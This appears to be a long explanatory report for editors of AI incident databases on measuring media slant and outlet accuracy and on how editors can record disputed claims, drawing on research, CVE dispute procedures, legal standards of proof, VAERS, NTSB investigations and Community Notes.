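Slant is an outlet's lean toward one political side, in its wording and framing or in its choice of stories. Accuracy is how often its factual statements are true. An outlet can be both slanted and accurate, as Groseclose and Milyo (2005) show in *A Measure of Media Bias* with two stories from March 2002. The New York Times reported that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people who earned over $100,000. The Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses in three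 states. Both stories were true, but a liberal is more likely to mention the audits and a conservative the opera houses. Groseclose and Milyo believe that for every invented story, there are hundreds, maybe thousands, of cases where a journalist chose a story that one side is more likely to mention.

This kind of slant distorts totals more than single records. Suppose two companies' chatbots each cause 50 harmful incidents in a year, and a newspaper hostile to one company accurately reports 40 of its incidents and 10 of its competitor's. An editor who relied only on that newspaper would write 50 accurate records, and a chart of them would show one company causing 80% of the incidents.

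### Citations of think tanks

Groseclose, a political scientist, and Milyo, an economist, scored 20 news outlets on the scale that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, uses to rate members of Congress by their votes. A high score means liberal. They worked in three steps:

1. They counted how often members of Congress cited each of 200 think tanks and policy groups from 1993 to 2002, and noted the members' ADA scores.
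2. They counted how often each outlet's news stories cited the same groups. They left out editorials and citations that only criticized a group.
3. They gave each outlet the score of a member of Congress who would cite the groups in the same proportions.

Supporters of Al Gore coded about half of the data, and supporters of George W. Bush coded the other half. On Groseclose and Milyo's scale, where higher scores are more liberal, the average voter scored 50.1, the average Republican in Congress 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter. The New York Times scored 73.7, about the same as Senator Joe Lieberman, a moderate Democrat, while Fox News' *Special Report* scored 39.7. Groseclose and Milyo were surprised to find that the news pages of the Wall Street Journal were the most liberal, at 85.1.

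The method works only if reporters and politicians cite think tanks for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012) doubts this in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* Reporters often want an expert, while politicians want support. Groseclose and Milyo's counts make this plausible. The news outlets cited the Council on Foreign Relations 403 times, nine times as often as members of Congress did. Members of Congress cited the National Taxpayers Union 566 times, nine times as often as the outlets did. The method treats both gaps as evidence of liberal slant, although reporters may need foreign policy experts more than campaigners against taxes.

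The political scientist John Gasper found that the liberal slant almost disappears when the taxpayers' group is left out, as Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder report on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize research. Puglisi and Snyder instead compared newspapers' endorsements on state ballot measures with the way people voted, and found that newspapers were on average almost exactly as liberal or conservative as the median voter in their home state. The papers were more liberal than voters on social questions such as gay marriage and more conservative on economic ones such as the minimum wage, so an outlet's general score may be a poor guide to its slant on a particular subject.

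The statistician Andrew Gelman (2007) admired Groseclose and Milyo's attempt to measure media bias but thought "bias" was the wrong word, because it implies a deviation from the truth, which they did not measure. Groseclose and Milyo had already written that their definition has nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and had suggested that readers who find this confusing substitute "slant".

### Phrases from Congress

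In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured newspapers' slant by their wording. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro used a statistical test to find the 1,000 phrases that divided the parties most clearly, then counted them in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers.

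One measure of newspaper slant starts by estimating, for each phrase, how much more often politicians from more Republican districts used it. A newspaper's slant is then an estimate of how Republican its district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

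Newspapers' slant mostly seemed to follow their readers' politics, which explained about 20% of its variation. Ownership explained about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Critics who blame a newspaper's owner for its slant may therefore be mistaken.

The measure ignores what a phrase means in context. "Grand Ole Opry", the country music show, appears among the most Republican phrases, and "Rosa Parks" among the most Democratic. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from its frequent use of "African American", which Democrats in Congress said more often than Republicans did.

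Even for ordinary newspapers, the scores are rough. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the method to members of Congress, the estimates correlated at 0.61 with their actual ideology, as measured by their districts' votes. Squaring that figure gives 37%, so they concluded that about 63% of the variation among newspapers was probably noise. If scores follow a bell curve, a newspaper that scores one standard deviation to the right of the average still has about a 22% chance of actually being to the left of it.

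The two methods also agree less than they seem to, and leaving out one outlet can change whether they confirm or contradict each other. Nyhan found a weak correlation of 0.36 between their scores for the six outlets that both had covered. Without the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose thought the phrase method had miscoded, the correlation was 0.94. Removing the Washington Times instead gives −0.90.

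Gentzkow and Shapiro say that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of true reporting. Nyhan prefers their method but thinks all research on media bias lacks such a standard, because people don't agree on what unbiased reporting would be. He also notes that a newspaper in the political center can be wrong.

### Judgments by people and language models

For *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) recruited 749 people online to judge about 10,500 political articles. The articles came from 803,146 stories that 15 American outlets published in 2013, of which a program classified 14% as political. The judges rated how favorable each article was to Democrats and, separately, to Republicans. The study measures an outlet's slant as the average difference between the two ratings.

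The outlets fell in the expected order from left to right, but much closer together than most people would guess. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, where Budak works, they also chose similar stories, except for political scandals. Outlets showed their politics mainly by criticizing the other party and seldom by praising their own. Many AI incidents resemble scandals, with a culprit and an embarrassing failure, so outlets may also differ in which incidents they cover.

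The main limit of this method is that a judge who reads one article can't see what the reporter left out. The stories are also from 2013, and American politics has changed a good deal since then.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have since automated the judging. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes how they use language models to label hundreds of articles a day by topic, tone and political lean. The collection has run continuously since January 2024, so a user can see which topics one outlet covers and another ignores. But any political bias in the models could skew every label in the same direction, and labeling more articles would not remove that error.

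The paper also describes false equivalence, a bias that is hard to detect, in which a reporter presents two very unequal views as if they were balanced. For example, an article on an accident might look neutral to a reader or a model if it gave a company's unsupported denial as much space as an authenticated maintenance log. An editor who prefers neutral-looking sources could end up with a worse record.

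### How accurate outlets are

Several organizations rate news sites for quality, meaning mostly accuracy and good editorial practice. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into one list of 11,520 sites.

This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the lists include both large newspapers and hoax sites, and almost any competent rater will put a newspaper above a hoax site. Those easy cases can produce a high correlation even if raters disagree about Fox News and CNN, which partisans argue about most. The sets of ratings may also share origins. Iffy.news, for example, builds its index of unreliable sites from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

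Partisans can also object that the experts are mostly liberals. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand addressed this in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). In two experiments, almost 2,000 Americans rated their trust in 60 mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published fabricated stories. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than the other two kinds. When Pennycook and Rand gave the parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

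In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the time of the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as accounts that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality sites, even when the sites were rated by a politically balanced panel or by Republicans only. A neutral rule against sharing such sites would therefore have led to more suspensions on the right.

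A panel of Republicans found the difference too, which is evidence against the charge that liberal experts invented it. This doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because the participants did not check any stories, and people of both parties may simply repeat an outlet's reputation. Pennycook and Rand found that the public's ratings became much worse when they removed people who did not know a source. The method seems to work partly because people distrust names they have never heard of, which is sensible for a hoax site but unfair to a good local newspaper. Local newspapers are sometimes the only outlets to report an AI incident, so an editor who filtered sources with these ratings would lose some of the best evidence.

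Like a letter grade for a whole outlet, a site's rating also says little about any one story.

### When the raters become the dispute

People attack bias ratings the same way they attack news reports. After Groseclose and Milyo published their results, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, responded with *Former fellows at conservative think tanks issued flawed UCLA-led study*. The headline is about the researchers' careers, although the article also criticizes their method. Their careers are a reason to check the method carefully, but the problem with the National Taxpayers Union would be the same if two liberals had done the counting.

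AllSides, a company that rates outlets from left to right, takes Groseclose's findings into account along with its own methods, so an editor who cited both AllSides and Groseclose would count some of the same evidence twice. AllSides also attributes to Groseclose a score of 55.1 for the Wall Street Journal's news pages, 30 points below the score in the 2005 paper. It attributes to him a score for the Detroit Free Press as well, which the paper did not cover.

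NewsGuard has faced the most serious challenge. Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded the company in 2018 to rate news sites, and advertisers use its scores to decide where to place ads. A site can earn up to 100 points on nine published criteria. Only 22 points depend directly on whether it repeatedly publishes false content. The rest depend on criteria such as corrections, deceptive headlines, conflicts of interest and the labeling of ads. A site that failed only the test for false content would score 78, which NewsGuard calls "generally credible". Because the score combines accuracy with openness, an editor who wants to know about accuracy has to read the explanation behind it.

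Conservative publishers and Republican officials accuse NewsGuard of steering advertisers away from conservative sites. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, demanded records from NewsGuard while investigating advertising boycotts. That year the FTC also allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that the new company not steer clients away from publishers because of their politics. NewsGuard believes the FTC worded the condition to exclude its ratings. It sued the agency in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

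Both sides have a reasonable concern. If many advertisers rely on one company's scores, a mistaken score can cost a publisher much of its income, and publishers can't vote the raters out. NewsGuard, however, publishes its criteria and reasons, and says that some conservative sites outscore liberal competitors. A government that penalizes a company for its ratings of the press also influences which publishers survive, and it has more power to do so than the company does.

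Wikipedia's volunteers have a similar argument over their list of often-discussed sources. They debate each source in public and then mark it as, for example, generally reliable, generally unreliable or deprecated (rarely to be used). They rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but not on everything else. They have also rejected left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that the site showed ideological bias, and he gave the list as an example. At about the same time Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its fiercest critics, proposed that it abolish its source blacklists.

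Critics are right that the list rejects more prominent outlets on the right than on the left. The volunteers may be biased, or the rejected outlets may make more mistakes, and counting rejections can't show which. Mosleh and colleagues made the same point about suspended accounts. To find out, checkers, ideally from both parties, would have to review a sample of stories from accepted and rejected outlets without knowing where each story came from.

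The editors of an incident database could save a lot of work by using Wikipedia's list or NewsGuard's scores. But they would also take on these disputes, and a critic could reject a record because of a rating that had no bearing on it.

### Which AI stories journalists tell

Slant in the choice of stories matters more to an incident database than slant in wording, because an editor can rewrite a loaded phrase but can't record an event that no one reported.

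In *There is no liberal media bias in which news stories political journalists choose to cover* (2020), Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles tested how journalists choose stories. They wrote to thousands of American political journalists on behalf of a fictitious candidate for a state legislature and asked about coverage, randomly varying the candidate's politics from strongly conservative to strongly progressive. Most of the journalists who revealed their politics were liberal, but they were about as willing to cover a conservative as a progressive. In *Journalists may be liberal, but this doesn't affect which candidates they choose*, Hassell, Holbein and Miles attribute this to journalists' training and strong professional norms of balance.

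The evidence is good but less settled than the paper's title suggests. Hassell (2018) reported the opposite result in the abstract for a talk. In a large survey of reporters and editors, combined with an experiment on the same people, reporters were more interested in candidates who shared their ideology and party. The later paper has stronger evidence behind it, but the reversal suggests that the result may depend on how researchers analyze the data. Answering a candidate's email also differs from spending months investigating an AI company. Norms of balance give reporters a clear rule for covering two candidates in an election, but not for choosing which of a hundred faulty algorithms to write about.

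*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere, compared more than 7,500 articles about AI. Liberal outlets were more negative than conservative ones, mainly because they were more worried that AI would worsen racial, gender and income inequality. The researchers counted the Wall Street Journal as conservative, though Groseclose and Milyo had found its news pages the most liberal of 20 outlets. The articles are from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before conservatives had grievances such as Gemini's historical images, so the difference may have narrowed since or moved to other subjects.

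If the pattern that Yi and colleagues found persists, the AIID's many reports from liberal outlets probably give it a higher ratio of records about discriminatory algorithms to records about chatbots that insult conservatives than a more even mix of sources would. Nobody seems to have measured this, and geography may matter more than politics. In the data that Agarwal and Nene collected in May 2024, AIAAIC linked 424 of its 905 incidents to the United States alone, compared with 53 to China and 21 to India.

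### From a harm to a record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six steps a harm must pass through before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and get it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

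Small differences at each step compound into large ones. Suppose an incident must pass six steps to reach the database, and a fatal crash has a 95% chance of passing each one while an unfair credit score has a 70% chance. The crash then has a 74% chance of reaching the database (0.95^6), and the credit score has a 12% chance (0.70^6). The crash is about six times as likely to get a record, although it is less than one and a half times as likely to pass any single step.

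In the framework's examples, a database will very probably include an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online and leads to a company statement. It will probably miss a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist notices the pattern. This difference can arise without political bias but still look like it. Someone who cares mostly about discrimination will think the database ignores the poor, while someone at a chatbot company will think the editors focus too much on chatbots.

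The people who submit reports also shape the database. In May 2024 seven contributors, counting all anonymous contributors as one, accounted for more than 70% of the AIID's incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven incidents about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police technology. The count of seven may therefore reflect the editors' interests as much as problems with ShotSpotter.

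The number of reports attached to an incident has the same weakness. The database's founders had hoped it would show how much interest an incident attracted, but *From Incidents to Insights* explains that one prolific submitter often supplies most of the reports. One such submitter told the researchers they stopped looking when further articles added nothing new or time ran out. A record may therefore have 30 reports because one person had time to find them. A partisan who cites the number as proof of public outrage, or of a media campaign, is reading too much into it.

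### What a rising total measures

Politicians and campaigners like to quote the growing number of AI incidents. The number depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

Any of the three can raise the total. *A pragmatic classification framework* tries to separate them in one painful case, conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its estimates for 2024 and 2025 show how differently the measures can move:

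| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
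| Share of conversations with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

AIM's raw count grew almost tenfold, but most of the growth came from duplicates and from general articles about chatbots and mental health. The estimated number of harmful replies grew by about two-thirds, while the chance of getting one in such a conversation fell by almost half. A critic of AI companies and a defender could each quote a true figure from this table and reach opposite conclusions.

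The estimates are rough. They rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots perform similarly. OpenAI measured harmful replies in "challenging" conversations, so the 60% and the 33% are probably too high for conversations in general. If they are too high by the same proportion in both years, the trend still holds. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated about a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, and about a 10% chance that both were growing. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

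Changes in a database's method can also change its total. The OECD's older program worked with English-language articles, so a jump in AIM's numbers after November 2024 could come partly from the language models that replaced that program.

An editor can still quote a total as a minimum. Claiming that a type of incident is becoming more common requires an estimate of how much people use the system, and claiming that one company's products are worse than another's requires that estimate for both companies.

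### What an editor may do with a slant score

A slant score is useful for deciding where to look next. If all the reports on an incident come from outlets that score on the left, an editor can search conservative outlets for a fact, a denial or an earlier incident that the others missed. A report from an outlet that would have preferred a different story may also be stronger evidence, as the earlier example of the friendly newspaper showed. If the search finds nothing, the editor can record that in a note:

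> All reports on this incident come from national newspapers. On December 1 we also searched five conservative outlets and found no coverage.

The note shows readers that the editor looked for coverage. The editor draws no conclusion from the outlets' silence, since they may have had no reporter on the subject.

Slant scores can also help editors estimate how many incidents they are missing. Epidemiologists estimate the size of a population from the overlap between two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose left-leaning outlets reported 60 AI incidents in a month, right-leaning outlets reported 40, and 24 incidents appeared in both groups. The left-leaning outlets reported 24 of the 40 incidents in right-leaning outlets, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, the total was 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two groups together reported 76, so both missed about 24. The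 true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to cover dramatic events, which makes the overlap larger than chance would. Editors could also check whether their database includes the 16 incidents that appeared only in right-leaning outlets.

Editors should not infer from a slant score that a claim is false. Suppose two newspapers are equally hostile to an AI company and never print anything good about it. Both report 80% of the true accusations against it, but one checks its facts and prints only 10% of the false accusations, while the other prints 60% of them. A reader who thinks an accusation has a 20% chance of being true should raise that to 67% after reading it in the careful newspaper, but only to 25% after reading it in the careless one. Both newspapers could still get the same slant score, because a measure based on wording would reflect their hostility but not their fact-checking.

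An editor also should not print the score beside the source. The scores are noisy enough that some of the labels would be wrong, and many readers would take "left-leaning" to mean "unreliable".

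## Writing down a disputed claim: attribution, status labels and correction

An editor who keeps slant scores out of a record still has to show readers which claims people contest. Suppose several newspapers report that an AI system was running during an accident, and the company denies it. The editor has four choices:

| Choice | What the editor writes |
|---|---|
| Assert the claim | "The system was running." |
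| Attribute it | "Two technicians told reporters that the system was running." |
| Label it | "Disputed: the system was running. The company says staff had switched it off." |
| Leave it out | Nothing about the system |

### The case for and against each choice

Stating a claim as fact is the clearest choice, and the right one for anything readers can check themselves. An editor who writes that a court "reportedly" issued a ruling, with the ruling attached, casts doubt on something certain. But when editors state a claim as fact, they are responsible for it, and if it turns out to be wrong, critics can cite the error as a reason to distrust every other record.

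Attributing a disputed claim is safer than stating it as fact because the sentence stays true even if the claim is false. Naming the source also lets readers who distrust it discount the claim. The AI Incident Database's usual wording, "reportedly", is much less useful. If editors put the word on nearly every claim, true or false, it doesn't help readers judge which claims are true. It doesn't offer much legal protection either, since in English law a person who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first made it.

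A "disputed" label shows readers both positions at once. Critics object that such labels reward bad faith, because a company could easily dispute every accusation, and the label would then show only that the company had denied the claim. Labels also change how people read unlabeled claims. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more inclined to believe the false headlines without them. Similarly, a "disputed" label on one claim in an incident record could make the other claims look settled.

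Leaving a claim out makes sense when nobody will stand behind it, or when publishing it would expose a private person for little benefit. Leaving it out because of pressure is a bad idea, because readers can't see what is missing and the objector is encouraged to object again.

Under the corroboration rule, an editor asserts a claim if it has one checkable document or two separate origins behind it, and otherwise attributes it. The editor should add "disputed" only when somebody gives a reason for doubting that particular claim.

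### Wikipedia's rule on attribution

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should state uncontested facts in the encyclopedia's own voice and attribute opinions and seriously contested claims to whoever holds them. For example, an editor may write that named experts have praised a baseball player's skill, but not that the player is the best.

An attribution has to identify who is making the claim. Wikipedia's style guide says editors should avoid phrases such as "some people say" and, if they write "alleged", make clear who is making the allegation. Most AIID titles would fail this test because Atherton and McGregor's guide keeps outlet names out of them. An editor could still write "according to a police report" or "users say", since neither names an outlet.

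Wikipedia's guidelines also warn that attribution can mislead. Crediting one newspaper with the news that the sun will set in the west suggests that others disagree, and so does writing "According to the Guardian, Sullivan & Cromwell apologized."

The weak point of Wikipedia's policy on seriously contested claims is the word "seriously". Editors decide whether a claim is seriously contested by looking at sources they consider reliable, and critics such as Ted Cruz and Larry Sanger reject their choice of sources. An incident database can avoid part of this dispute by asking whether anyone, whatever their politics, has given a reason against the claim.

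### The "disputed" tag on software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gave the AIID the idea of numbering incidents, has used a dispute label for years. Nearly 500 organizations, many of them software companies, issue the numbers and write the records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), anyone who disagrees with a record, or with a decision to issue a number, may dispute it. The CVE Program (2022) set out the procedure:

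1. The objector writes down the reasons, preferably with evidence, and sends them to the organization that issued the number.
2. The organization acknowledges the dispute within three business days.
3. It consults the people concerned and normally decides within another five business days.
4. If it agrees, it corrects the record. If it refuses, the objector can appeal to up to three higher bodies.
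5. If the appeals show that the objection is valid but the organization still won't change the record, another organization adds the "disputed" tag and the reasons.

Some CVE records carry the "disputed" tag from the start, because people agree that a bug exists but not that it is a security flaw. The CVE Program revised its dispute procedure in July 2025 after users complained that it felt like a "black box", according to the program's *CVE Announce* (2025).

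A "disputed" tag leaves the CVE number and record in place. Whoever adds the tag must explain the dispute in the record, and member organizations must show both the tag and the explanation wherever they display the entry. Rejection is a separate step that withdraws the record. According to *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the podcast We Speak CVE, a tag can be temporary or indefinite. Under the rules, an organization that can't decide whether something is a flaw should issue a number anyway, so that people can discuss the same thing.

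People rarely use the "disputed" tag. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE board member Tod Beardsley, counted 40,480 records labeled 2025. Only 120 of them carried the tag in January 2026, and another 18 had gone from disputed to rejected. Software companies also dislike public records of their failures, so the low count is some evidence that a dispute label need not attract many bad-faith disputes. But many of those companies issue their own CVE numbers and can decline to create a record. Beardsley also allows that the process may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it.

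The daniel.haxx.se blog post *a CVE dispute* shows how tiresome these disputes can be. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had refused to issue a CVE number for a bug that he thought almost nobody could exploit. The person who found the bug disputed the refusal in February 2026. The CVE Program asked the maintainer for his reasons three times, got essentially the same answer each time, and agreed with him on June 24, more than four months after the dispute began.

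A tag can also have effects that nobody intended. Ray is a program from the company Anyscale for running AI workloads on many computers. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) describes how an outsider could use Ray to run any code, and the US cybersecurity agency scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The entry is tagged "disputed" and gives Anyscale's reason, that Ray's documentation says not to use it outside a strictly controlled network.

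Attackers exploited the flaw between September 2023 and March 2024, according to *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking methods. Oligo Security, a security vendor, reports in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* that some automated scans did not show the disputed flaw, so companies that relied on those scans would have had no warning. The attacks began before the flaw had a record, so the missing warnings can't explain all of them.

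Anyscale and the researchers seem to have agreed about what the software did, but they disagreed about whether to call it a flaw. The "disputed" tag applied to the whole record, so a program that filtered out disputed entries also discarded the part nobody contested. An incident database should therefore attach the label to the specific claim in dispute.

The CVE Board (2025) discussed permanently disputed records in October 2025. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, while others thought it more useful to show both views and let users decide. For an AI incident, showing both views is better while the facts are unresolved. If a court later settles the point, the editor should say so and stop presenting the two views as equals.

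### Reasonable grounds and courtroom standards

UN commissions of inquiry have to write about atrocities that governments deny, often without access to the country. Most use the standard "reasonable grounds to believe". The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, considered it met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person to believe that an event had happened.

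This is a low standard by the measure of a criminal court. The International Criminal Court uses nearly the same words for the first of its three stages:

| Standard | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | UN inquiries; an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court |
| Substantial grounds to believe | The International Criminal Court's decision to send a case to trial |
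| More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some American civil cases, such as many fraud claims |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions |

The order is approximate because these courts work under different systems and only "more likely than not" has an agreed number, which is anything above 50%. The same event can meet one standard and fail another. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two killings, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the deaths, but neither verdict shows that the other jury made a mistake.

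An editor should name the body that made a finding and the standard it applied, for example "a civil jury found it more likely than not", rather than writing only "officially found". Otherwise, partisans will present a commission's finding as a conviction, or an acquittal as proof that nothing happened.

Editors who have only read news reports shouldn't claim to have "reasonable grounds" of their own. UN commissions interview witnesses and usually look for independent confirmation, whereas an editor with six newspaper articles has read other people's accounts of such interviews.

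### What happened to an open register of vaccine reports

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) publishes unverified reports on a subject that divides the parties. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration have run it since 1990. Anyone can report an illness or death that followed a vaccination, without showing that the vaccine caused it. The doctor Jim Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff deleted it only after contacting him and getting his permission.

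In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The number came from VAERS and was real, but the government required doctors to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever they thought had caused it. Roughly 1% of American adults die in a year, so if 100 million received an injection of plain water, about 19,000 would die within a week (100 million × 0.01 / 52). Well over 100 million Americans had received a vaccine by then, so even a harmless one could have produced thousands of reports.

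VAERS is useful, though some of Carlson's critics called it worthless. In April 2021, six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine led the agencies to pause its use, and later research confirmed the link. The disorder is so rare that six cases were more than chance would explain. The same kind of report can be almost no evidence for one claim and strong evidence for another, depending on how often the event happens anyway.

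The agencies warn users on the VAERS website that reports don't establish cause, but people can quote a total without the warning. AIID totals have the same weakness. Instead of a single total, editors could publish separate counts of incidents that an official body has confirmed, that a company has admitted and that are only alleged. The most easily copied figures would then include the caveat.

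The AIID has one advantage over VAERS because its editors require a public source and a plausible role for the AI system. They would not create a record for a claim like the Hulk report. An incident database that accepted every submission to avoid charges of bias would collect unreliable reports as VAERS does, with fewer scientists to sort them out.

### Preserving the evidence

Even a carefully worded claim can be hard to defend if its source disappears. Without the archived copy of the US health department's childhood illness report, for example, readers would have to trust journalists' accounts of the original.

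The *Berkeley Protocol*, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office published in 2020, sets standards for using online material in investigations. Its method would work for incident records in simplified form:

1. Capture the page. Save its address, a full image, the underlying code and any pictures or video, along with the date, the time and the name of the person who saved it.
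2. Hash the files. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string.
3. Keep the original untouched and work on a copy.
4. Record the chain of custody, a list of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it.
5. Log every later change to the record, with the reason.

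Anyone can recompute the file's hash years later to check whether the file has changed, but the hash doesn't show whether the page was accurate or whether the editor forged the file before hashing it. The editor can answer accusations of forgery by also saving the page with an outside archive, because a critic would then have to suspect both organizations.

The AIID keeps the full text of its reports, and Atherton and McGregor describe this as preservation work in which editors must not silently rewrite the content. But text alone loses the pictures and layout, and once the original page is gone, readers can't check that the stored copy matches it. Capturing and hashing every article would be a lot of work for a small team, so editors could limit this to company statements, government pages and social media posts, which their authors can change most easily.

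### Interested parties in crash investigations

Somebody still has to decide what the evidence shows. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, lets organizations with a stake in the outcome help establish the facts but not decide the conclusion. After a plane crash, it names "parties" such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. They provide engineers and other specialists, who work in groups under NTSB investigators and review the factual notes. Lawyers and insurers can't take part.

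The parties may submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board votes on the "probable cause". American law bars the use of the board's conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, so they pose a little less risk to the companies involved.

This arrangement gives the NTSB expertise it could not afford, and a company that checked the facts can't easily reject them later. But the companies expect lawsuits, and a RAND study published in 2000 warned that their interests could conflict with the investigation's. Victims' families get briefings but can't join the groups.

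In 2018, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot system died in a crash in Mountain View, California, and the company published details suggesting he had not been paying attention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation for releasing information before investigators had checked it, though Tesla said it had withdrawn on its own. In 2020, the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that the driver had not responded, probably because a game on his phone distracted him. Tesla was partly right about the driver, but a record based on its statement would have left out Autopilot's role.

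An incident database can copy the division of labor, although it can't demand logs or bar anyone from talking to the press. Editors could send the factual claims to the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, and ask each to point out errors by a fixed date. The editors would publish the replies and correct any errors, but the parties would not decide how the record describes cause and blame.

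### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, on Musk's social network X, lets users decide which notes appear on misleading posts. Contributors write short notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it well, a method called bridging.

The program models each rating with a formula, which Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give as:

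predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The term f_u is the rater's position on a spectrum of viewpoints, which the program infers from past ratings, not party membership. The term f_n measures how much a note appeals to one end of that spectrum, and i_n is the approval that remains after accounting for viewpoint and generosity. X's published rules normally require an i_n of at least 0.40.

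Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and there are two camps, at +1 and −1. Ninety raters come from the first camp and ten from the second:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful in the first camp | 95% | 65% |
| Rated helpful in the second camp | 15% | 65% |
| Rated helpful overall | 87% | 65% |
| f_n | 0.40 | 0 |
| i_n | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Appears on X | No | Yes |

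The formula gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.95 for Note A in the first camp and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.15 in the second. The note is much more popular overall, but viewpoint explains most of its support. (The real program also penalizes large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it credits approval to viewpoint wherever it can.)

Agreement is slow and uncommon. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined 1.6 million notes from the program's first four years. Only 8.3% reached helpful status, after an average of 26 hours, by which time most of a post's audience has usually seen it. Almost 88% had no verdict. Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, none of which appeared.

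Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed Community Notes later lost their helpful status and were no longer shown, more often on political and health posts. Once a note was public, people who shared its writer's views rated it up and people with opposing views rated it down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes organized efforts on Telegram to get published notes hidden again by voting on them.

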